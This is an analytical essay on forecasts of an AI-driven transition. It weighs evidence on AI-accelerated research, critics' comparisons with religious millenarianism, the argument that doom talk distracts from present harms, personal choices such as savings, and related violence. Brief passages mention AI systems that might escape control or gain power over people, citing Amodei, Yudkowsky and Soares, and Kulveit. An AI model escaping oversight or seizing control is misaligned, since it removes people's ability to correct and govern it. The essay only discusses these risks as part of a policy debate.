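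Anthropic's starting code must contain some easy gains if one person can quadruple its speed in a day. The contestants had already used up most of their easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and mentions several well-known researchers who think agents are still picking only the low-hanging fruit.

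Anthropic's conclusion about its overall pace was much more modest than its figures for code. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress for a sustained period. METR's higher estimate in November implied a speed-up of only about 1.7 times.

Even if AI makes each employee four times as fast, the project as a whole can easily speed up by much less. Suppose a project takes 50 days of human work and 50 days of waiting for computers to run experiments. If AI makes the people four times as fast, the project takes 62.5 days instead of 100, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

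### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated which row of the table describes AI. They assumed that the efficiency of AI software and the research effort behind it, counting both staff and computing power, had each been tripling every year. On those assumptions, each doubling of efficiency had taken about twice as much effort as the one before.

For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency would have to make AI research at least twice as productive. A doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

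To compare this with what has happened, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9 per cent a point, which is too little to keep progress from slowing. In the table's terms, a doubling of efficiency would make research about 1.5 times as productive, but the next doubling would take twice the effort. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take about 16 and the third about 22. A lower and more realistic figure for the staff's productivity would make progress slow faster.

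This calculation averages over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so it may understate the effect at the end of that period. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 19 per cent, above the threshold. In their note for METR, the two authors call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper is therefore fair evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself up to the middle of 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

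The threshold also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next AI better. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, consider what would happen if abundant AI spread through the economy and sped up other technologies and the production of goods. This wider feedback loop could make up for a weak one inside the laboratories, but it would work more slowly because people would have to build the data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

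An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that training an AI involves two equally expensive stages, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they made that stage free, the total cost would fall by half and then stop falling. Or the acceleration could be narrow, with AI improving very quickly at work that a computer can check, such as programming and parts of mathematics, and hardly at all at work where success is difficult to define. The loop depends on programming, so it could run for some time without changing most people's lives.

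### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson made the argument from difficulty in 1998, before anyone had data on AI research. He said some of Vinge's readers imagined an engineer that keeps making itself 1 per cent smarter, more quickly each time. This leads to an explosion only if each improvement is as hard as the last, but in practice people make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable concepts early, so further years of schooling eventually add less.

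Hanson also pointed out that average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating, and that computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up the improvement of computer chips. The second example is especially good because engineers use computers to design the chips for better computers. This loop had run for decades, and progress stayed steady as the work got harder. A defender can reply that people still did the parts of the job that computers could not, so nobody has seen what happens when machines do all of it.

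His other objection was that faster thinking makes certain kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not permanently speed up its growth. In the email debate with Hal Finney and colleagues, he supported this by observing that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years although brains had not become any faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on progress. Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers would matter much more once their combined power exceeded that of all human brains.

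Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. He estimated that if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing as fast as it was then, the economy might double every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough to count as Vinge's scenario. But the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Hanson doubted that the change would be sudden, but even at his cautious estimate, it would be one of the largest in history.

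### More's brakes

In the same symposium, More questioned whether machines as intelligent as people would quickly produce something much more intelligent. He observed that people already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves much smarter. Machines that thought faster would still have to wait for experimental results. More conceded that millions of such machines working together would bring "impressively swift improvements".

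More's concession has become important because companies can now run as many copies of an AI as their chips allow. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. His point about experiments has held up better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

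More's second doubt was about the effect on everyone else. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of other people and organisations, and would mostly have to work at their pace. The available evidence supports him. Cunningham and colleagues mention a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

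Max More returned to the subject in June 2025 with the essay *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, and again in August with *The Non-Singular Singularity*. He still expected a surge, but thought that obstacles including old business systems, company structures, differing regulations, and distrust of new technology would delay the effects of AI. The delay would not necessarily make those effects small; electricity, for example, took decades to spread through industry and then changed it completely.

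The obstacles to adopting AI are also weakest inside the AI companies. An engineer at Anthropic who wants to use Claude to improve Claude does not have to persuade a cautious customer or replace a bank's forty-year-old software. More's argument is therefore strong against a sudden change in the whole economy, but weaker against an acceleration that begins in a few laboratories.

### The expert panel

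In 2026, most specialists who gave a date for general AI expected it much later than the AI companies do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with excellent records.

These dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it existed, so the answers together imply a roughly 40 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050. The dates also rest on a demanding definition, which requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

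The median forecast of 2050 does not directly contradict a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because an AI could take over AI research long before it was better than nine out of ten lawyers and head teachers at their jobs. Still, few people who expected the superhuman researcher in 2027 would expect the broader ability to take another 23 years. The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

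### A society that reacts

More's brakes are mostly existing habits and institutions, but Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to create new ones. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control of the world. In one, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in work, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests, although no machine seizes power. In another, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses.

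Jedlička objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would restrain it. The people in them mostly look on while their lives get worse, but in the past people have often fought back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to develop differently in the United States, China and Europe, and thinks that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may come into conflict with people who have lost theirs to it.

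He calls the most extreme version of this a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect the technological one. They might build the machines sooner or prevent them altogether, in which case their response to the prediction would have made it false. One of the forces he identifies is eschatological talk about AI, which describes it as something that will save the world or end it. On this view, the religious tone of the prediction could alter events even if the prediction is false.

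His historical examples do not show that resistance would succeed. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the looms and threshing machines spread anyway. He also does not estimate how likely a social singularity is. But he has identified a gap in any forecast, such as Kurzweil's, that extends a technical trend for decades and assumes nobody will try to stop it.

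### Large, sudden and final change

The claim that a transition is approaching can mean three things. The first is that AI will greatly change human life. The second is that it will do so suddenly, within months or a few years. The third is that the change will be total or final, because it ends death, ends humanity, or permanently takes control away from people.

Any of these could be true without the others. Kulveit and colleagues describe a change that is final but gradual. Hanson's economy that doubles every two years would change a great deal, but its growth would have no end point. A burst of progress confined to programming might be sudden but leave most of life unchanged.

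The evidence most strongly supports the prediction of large change. AI systems can already do work that took skilled people days, and most organisations have hardly begun to use them. Anthropic argues that the world would change substantially even if AI stopped improving now, and says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious faults in important software within weeks. The executives' answers are a reason for caution because they show that most of this change has yet to happen.

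Whether the change will be sudden depends on the loop, and the evidence is mixed. The loop seems to have been too weak to sustain itself until recently, but it is getting stronger. In a small study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that one measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while skilled forecasters gave 8 per cent. Both groups answered before most of the 2026 results appeared.

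None of these measurements shows that the change will be total or final. A time horizon of a month would not mean that people could upload their minds, or that a machine would want to kill them. Kurzweil also has to be right about biology and the nature of the mind. Yudkowsky and Soares have to be right about what aims training produces and how much power a superintelligence could gain, and researchers have to investigate both questions by other means. A fast loop would make Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast more worrying, since people would have less time to develop safeguards, but it would not be evidence that the machines would be hostile or indifferent.

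Recent evidence is weakest for the predictions that remind critics of the Book of Revelation, which are those of perfection and of a final catastrophe. Predictions of large change resemble eschatology less. People expected great changes from electricity and the internet without sounding much like the Millerites, and sudden change satisfies only part of one of Cohn's marks. A critic who uses the comparison to dismiss the possibility of large change is therefore applying it where it fits least. But someone who cites METR's time horizons as a reason to expect immortality by 2045 has left out most of the argument.

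## Does expecting a transition distract from present choices?

Suppose AI does change human life greatly. Critics can still object to what the expectation does to people in the meantime. This is the argument from conduct:

1. People have limited attention, money and political effort.
2. When they expect a total change soon, they give less of these to present problems.
3. Present problems are more certain than the predicted ones, and people can do more about them.
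4. The expectation therefore does harm, even if it is partly true.

Sandberg's 1996 warning was an early version of the argument that expecting a transition distracts from present choices, and it described the people More called Passive Singularitarians. Critics have since applied the argument to governments, newspapers and whole fields of research. Unlike the argument from failed prophecies, it could hold even if the prediction is correct. For example, a doctor who rightly expects her hospital to close next year should still treat today's patients.

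### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made this argument carefully in *If and Then* (2007), when few people took superhuman machines seriously. He was writing about nanotechnology, which enthusiasts expected to bring endless life and universal abundance. He noticed that ethicists often began a sentence with a remote possibility and ended it with a demand for action now. They can legitimately say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was a kind of murder. They go wrong when they drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts that research will soon conquer ageing as an accomplice to murder.

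Nordmann called ethical concern "a scarce resource" and thought his colleagues were squandering it on debates about machines that would read minds. He thought that attention should go instead to the electrodes surgeons were already implanting in the brains of patients with tremors or severe depression. The electrodes let many of these patients live almost normally, but could also alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch.

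Nordmann also distrusted forecasts that only extended a trend. Paralysed patients spelling out words through a brain-computer link had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, this progress implied that such links might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling by concentration to the transmission of thoughts. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's forecast was too early, but closer to the truth than Nordmann's criticism suggested. He was right about the transmission of thoughts, since these implants pick up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat.

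Nordmann objected only to some "if" arguments. He accepted warnings about global warming because people had first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then for ways to stop it, instead of writing an ethics for life under water. By this standard, the argument Yudkowsky and Soares make has an acceptable form. The title of their book is an if-and-then sentence, but they treat the "if" as preventable and want governments to make sure that nobody builds the machine. Whether they have enough evidence for the "then" is a separate question.

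Nordmann thought Bostrom failed the test. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely, and compared this with creationists' demand for absolute proof from biologists. But Nordmann also advised looking at present evidence for the "if". That evidence has changed since 2007, enough that even the Forecasting Research Institute's cautious experts gave general AI a roughly 40 per cent chance by 2050.

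Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who studies how societies assess new technology, argued that people may speculate about distant technologies as long as they make clear what kind of knowledge they are claiming and do not present the result as applied ethics. Nordmann had similarly allowed that philosophers could take an improbable scenario seriously enough to learn from it without believing it.

### The quarrel of 2023

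In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website fast.ai, answered that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had probably begun. The essay argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres instead of trying to make the systems safe. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares,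 who do want the companies to stop.

In June *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". It also suggested that the stories suited technology companies, because a picture of AI as an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

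The argument had changed little by the autumn of 2026, when Philip Ball repeated it in Prospect. He quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that lawmakers who regulate a "future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies". Ball also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about whom the news treats as an expert. In Ball's account, interviewers either ignore the industry's critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Broadcast time is scarce, so if Hinton gets ten minutes to discuss extinction, nobody else can use them to discuss copyright or the electricity that data centres consume.

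### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Most people who made the distraction argument in 2023 had not measured any distraction. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

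Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another read about present dangers, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the responses. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

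The warnings had some effect. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause it 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third, the difference was 0.25 points. If the distraction argument is right, the same people should also have become less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Their ratings of those harms differed from the control group's as follows:

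| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked separately | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | not asked separately | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | not asked separately | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are increases, and the sixth is a fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought present harms would be. Hoes and Gilardi had recorded 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and with that many tests, a few are likely to look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05. They looked for it again in June with a larger sample and did not find it. Only the rise of 0.18 clearly passed the corrected test, and the researchers thought the question behind it had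 mixed up likelihood and seriousness.

Participants in every group of the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and that present harms were more likely. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the claim that alarming headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about the scarce resources the argument began with, because people can rate both dangers as very serious without having to choose between them, as a legislator with limited time must. The participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, which is unlikely to have made them expect the world to end. To learn whether that expectation displaces other work, researchers would have to follow the budgets of charities and governments, or the careers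 of people who come to believe the prediction.

Campaigners worry instead that hardly anyone acts on warnings of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that such warnings had not produced lasting public pressure on governments. They blamed people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in imagining exponential growth, and the lack of any link to their own lives. Their message tests with 1,063 people supported talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for a foundation that wants the public to press for controls on AI, and they were looking for effective messages rather than assessing the danger itself. If they are right, warnings of extinction can hardly be diverting public effort from present harms, since they attract so little of it.

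### Whether present problems should come first

Present problems are, almost by definition, more certain than predicted ones. Facial recognition systems have already misidentified people, while human extinction caused by machines is still a prediction. But people often prepare for a disaster that may not happen before they deal with smaller problems that are certain. A ship's captain, for example, slows down where there may be icebergs, even though this will make the passengers late.

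In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) used this principle against the editors of *Nature*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was not a neutral party, since he had helped found a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk.

His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while NASA's own engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100.

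For AI, Price suggested a stricter standard based on commercial flights, which have about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Even at those odds, a disaster that would kill all eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths. He argued that the editors of *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be sure the chance was that low. People who want to set the danger aside therefore have a heavier burden of proof than people who want to take it seriously.

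Taken alone, Price's principle would also require governments to prepare for the Rapture. Preachers who warn of it threaten unbelievers with eternal punishment, which is a bigger loss than extinction, and nobody can prove that the chance is zero. Price knew of a similar objection called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. He answered that the estimates for AI are far from tiny and come from leading researchers. That answer works only if the researchers have good reasons for their estimates, so the principle cannot replace evidence.

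The principle also identifies which dangers people should not ignore, but not how they should divide their money. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, an expected toll of 80 million. A programme that reduced this danger by one part in 10,000 would save 8,000 lives on average. If the same money could halve a present harm that was certain to kill 20,000 people, it would save 10,000. The money would then be better spent on the present harm, even though the expected toll from AI is 4,000 times larger. If the AI programme worked twice as well, it would be the better choice. Critics are therefore right that it matters how easily a problem can be remedied, but they have to compare particular remedies rather than just call one problem speculative.

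Defenders of the prediction reply more directly that preparing for a near transition is itself a present choice. A government that wants tests for dangerous systems, or a treaty against building them, has to act before the systems exist. Price quoted Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who study the effects of AI at Cambridge, on how decisions made now about a technology can limit later ones. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there will be no second attempt, people cannot wait until the subject becomes urgent before dealing with it.

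Some of these preparations would also help with present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. If companies had to let outsiders test their systems before release, for example, the testers could look for both racial bias and dangerous abilities. Other measures would not serve both purposes. An international halt to superintelligence would do nothing for a man the police had arrested because of a faulty match, and officials negotiating the halt would have less time for his case.

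Fear for civilisation has sometimes led people to work on the politics of their own time. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium, finds the psychological effects of technological doom "remarkably similar" to those of millenarian belief. But he also says that people who feared another world war after 1918 supported the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the construction of warships. T. A. Rickard, a writer on mining who warned in 1932 that modern weapons could destroy civilisation, asked whether people would mend their ways. The treaty did not prevent the Second World War, but these people treated the end of civilisation as preventable and did not neglect the present.

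Expecting a transition can also help the wrong people. Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the largest effect of warnings about imminent superintelligence has been to give AI companies more power than they deserve. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry's claims, does not dismiss the danger and wants more work on AI safety. Investors probably do pay more for a company whose product might take over the world economy, but they also respond to revenue, and it would be difficult to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the companies' own promises.

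### Savings and degrees

Some people have changed their personal plans because of the prediction. Soares told a reporter in 2025 that he was not saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. Elon Musk has also advised people not to save for retirement, but because he expects such abundance that people will work only if they enjoy it, much as some people still grow their own vegetables. Fortune reported his advice alongside a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55 per cent of American adults had enough savings to cover three months of expenses. Many of the people who heard Musk could lose a great deal if they followed his advice and he was wrong, a risk he does not face as the richest person in the world.

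A simple calculation shows how sure of a transition someone would have to be before they stopped saving. Suppose a person has 100 to divide between now and old age, and that savings earn no interest and count for nothing if the transition comes. Suppose also that each doubling of spending in either period adds the same satisfaction, so going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 40 to 80. Economists call this logarithmic utility.

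If the person saves *s* and the chance of a transition before old age is *p*, they want to maximize ln(100 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*s*). The maximum is at *s* = 100 × (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*), where an extra unit of money has the same expected value whether they spend it now or save it.

| Chance of the transition before old age | Best share to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% |
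| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 5% |

Someone who goes from thinking the transition impossible to giving it a 30 per cent chance should save only about a sixth less. Even if they give it a 50 per cent chance, they should save a third of their money. Only someone nearly certain of the transition would be justified in neglecting to save, because being almost penniless in old age would be so bad that it is worth guarding against even when it is fairly unlikely.

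Overestimating the chance is also the worse mistake. If a person acts as though the chance is 90 per cent when it is really 30, the expected loss of satisfaction equals that from losing 31 of the 100 at the start. The opposite mistake is equivalent to losing 23.

In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, a Vox article, Soares put the odds of doom "above 95 percent", and Yudkowsky has put them at 99.5. If these figures are the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone once somebody built it, a saver also needs to consider the chance that someone builds it in time. With a 60 per cent chance that someone does, and a 95 per cent chance that everyone then dies, the overall chance is 57 per cent, and the best share to save is 30 per cent. To justify saving nothing, a person has to be sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, when it would arrive,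 and that every attempt to stop it would fail.

The calculation leaves out interest, among other things, but including it would not change the shares, because with this kind of utility the greater reward for saving exactly offsets the smaller need to save. The assumption that savings become worthless matters much more. It fits extinction, and perhaps the abundance Musk predicts, but some people who expect a transition think they should save more, because if machines take over paid work, people may have to live on what they already own.

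Leaving university raises a similar problem. Alice Blair, who started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told *Forbes* she had worried that she "might not be alive to graduate", according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She left and became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement of May 2023, and she has no plans to return. Blair gave up her degree to work on the danger, which makes her the opposite of a Passive Singularitarian.

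The Atlantic essay *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* presents believers as people for whom politics and the economy hardly matter any more and who find it hard to care about getting a degree. That may be true of some believers. But the essay also lists "joining the cause" among the rational responses to the belief, and for Yudkowsky and Soares the cause is a treaty between governments, which requires politics.

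Some religious believers have also acted on their beliefs, as Blair did. Before the Judgement Day that Harold Camping predicted for May 2011, a retired New York transit worker named Robert Fitzpatrick spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements to warn people. His effort was wasted because the belief was false. Reporters covered all of these people because they had done something unusual, so their stories show that the expectation can change a life, but not how often it does. Most people who give the transition a moderate chance may still be paying into their pensions.

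### Fatalism, deference and violence

Believers can be fatalistic about either salvation or doom. Yudkowsky came close to fatalism about doom in 2022, when he wrote that humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI. But he told his readers to keep trying to improve the odds, and three years later he was campaigning for a halt. Fatalism would be more harmful among people with power. It gives company leaders the excuse Johnson described, that they had better be the ones to build the machine, and gives legislators an excuse not to pass a law.

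Critics also accuse people who fear AI of behaving like a cult. Price mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article quoting critics who thought the warnings sounded "closer to a religion than research". Shared language and admiration for Yudkowsky are weak evidence of a cult, since scientists also have jargon and heroes. Better evidence would be members obeying a leader against their own judgement, or losing their friends if they disagree.

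News organisations have described one small group in roughly those terms. The Associated Press and others have linked six deaths to the "Zizians", followers of a blogger called Ziz who came out of Californian circles interested in rationality and AI. Prosecutors have charged several of them with murder or other crimes, though charges don't prove guilt. The group had already turned against the organisations in those circles that work on AI. The deaths reportedly involved one member's parents, a dispute with a landlord and a shoot-out with border agents, and none was an attempt to stop a company from building AI. The case is much better evidence of the dangers of isolated groups with extreme ideas than of what happens to people who expect a transition.

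An attack in San Francisco in April 2026 was more closely connected with the prediction. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, travelled from Texas to kill Sam Altman. They say he threw a petrol bomb that set fire to a gate at Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. The police say they found a document on him about "our impending extinction". State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and other crimes. By July a preliminary hearing had been scheduled, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports, and details had emerged about his mental health. No court has yet decided what he did or why.

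The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay by the man accused of the attack, in which he asked whether people should lie back and let it happen, then praised the warrior who will kill for an idea. If he did what prosecutors allege, the problem was violent action rather than passivity. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, condemned the attack. It said that he had posted 34 messages on its public server in about two years, and that a moderator had warned him about one of them. PauseAI also argued that people with serious fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them. This is plausible, but PauseAI has an interest in making the argument because it offers people such an outlet.

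Believing that everyone is about to die makes violence easier to justify, because almost any harm looks small by comparison. But anyone who reasons this way must also believe that the violence would work. Burning one executive's gate does not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and it gives governments a reason to treat peaceful campaigners as a threat. The Vox article reports that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept bombing data centres if necessary, but they mean that governments should enforce a ban, as they might enforce a nuclear weapons treaty. That proposal is dangerous enough to need a very strong case, but it does not justify attacks by private individuals.

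Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995, and pleaded guilty in 1998. His main complaint was that industrial society destroys freedom, but his manifesto also warned that people might become so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whose friend had been badly injured by one of the bombs, discussed that passage in *Wired* in 2000. He condemned the murders but thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

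### The comparison as a weapon in policy

Several critics have used the comparison with religion in arguments about laws. In June 2023, three weeks before the *Nature* editorial appeared, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that concern about AI risk had become a cult with all the hallmarks of a millenarian one, and that its members' extreme beliefs should not determine the law. He compared the campaign for regulation to American Prohibition, which sincere Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because they could profit from it. Andreessen likened the believers in AI risk to the Baptists, and large AI companies that hope regulation will keep out smaller rivals to the bootleggers.

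*Nature*'s editors thought talk of doomsday helped companies avoid regulation, while Andreessen thought it helped them get regulation that suited them. Both effects are possible, since a company might welcome a law about distant dangers that costs it little and burdens its competitors. But critics who agree that the warnings serve the industry have not yet explained how, because they disagree about whether the warnings lead to more regulation or less.

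Andreessen fairly asked the people he was attacking what hypothesis they were testing and what would prove them wrong. Calling them a cult does not answer that question, and his own forecast needs the same test. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, expected AI to improve almost everything people care about, from education to science and even war. In a second essay that October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI down would lead to loss of life, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Nordmann had criticized almost exactly this kind of sentence sixteen years earlier. Andreessen presents the cures as a possibility in the first half and as a fact in the second, and so casts people who want to regulate AI as killers.

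Once people use the label "cult" for those who expect an apocalypse, they can easily apply it to others who have predicted no such thing. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used the phrase "doomer cult" for critics who wanted regulation and feared widespread job losses. These are the kind of present or near-term concerns that the distraction argument is meant to protect. A politician who answers a question about unemployment by talking about cults is changing the subject, as critics accuse believers of doing.

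In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI's risks. He complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had used the language of religion and science fiction to demand extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought the predictable backlash had left the issue politically stuck. In a 2024 essay, he had also objected to leaders hopeful about AI who talk about it like prophets leading their people to salvation.

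Amodei thinks the danger is real. Most of the 2026 essay is about systems that might escape control, help terrorists make biological weapons, keep dictators in power or put large numbers of people out of work, possibly within a few years. He wants laws that first require companies to disclose what they know, and stricter laws if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He uses the comparison more carefully than Andreessen does, because he applies it to how people argue and then examines the risks separately.

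Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, because measures that start small allow Anthropic to go on building the systems he describes. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that by the time the evidence is good enough for him, it may be too late to act on it. Their objection depends on how much warning people will get, and Amodei cannot answer it by pointing out that some of his critics sound religious.
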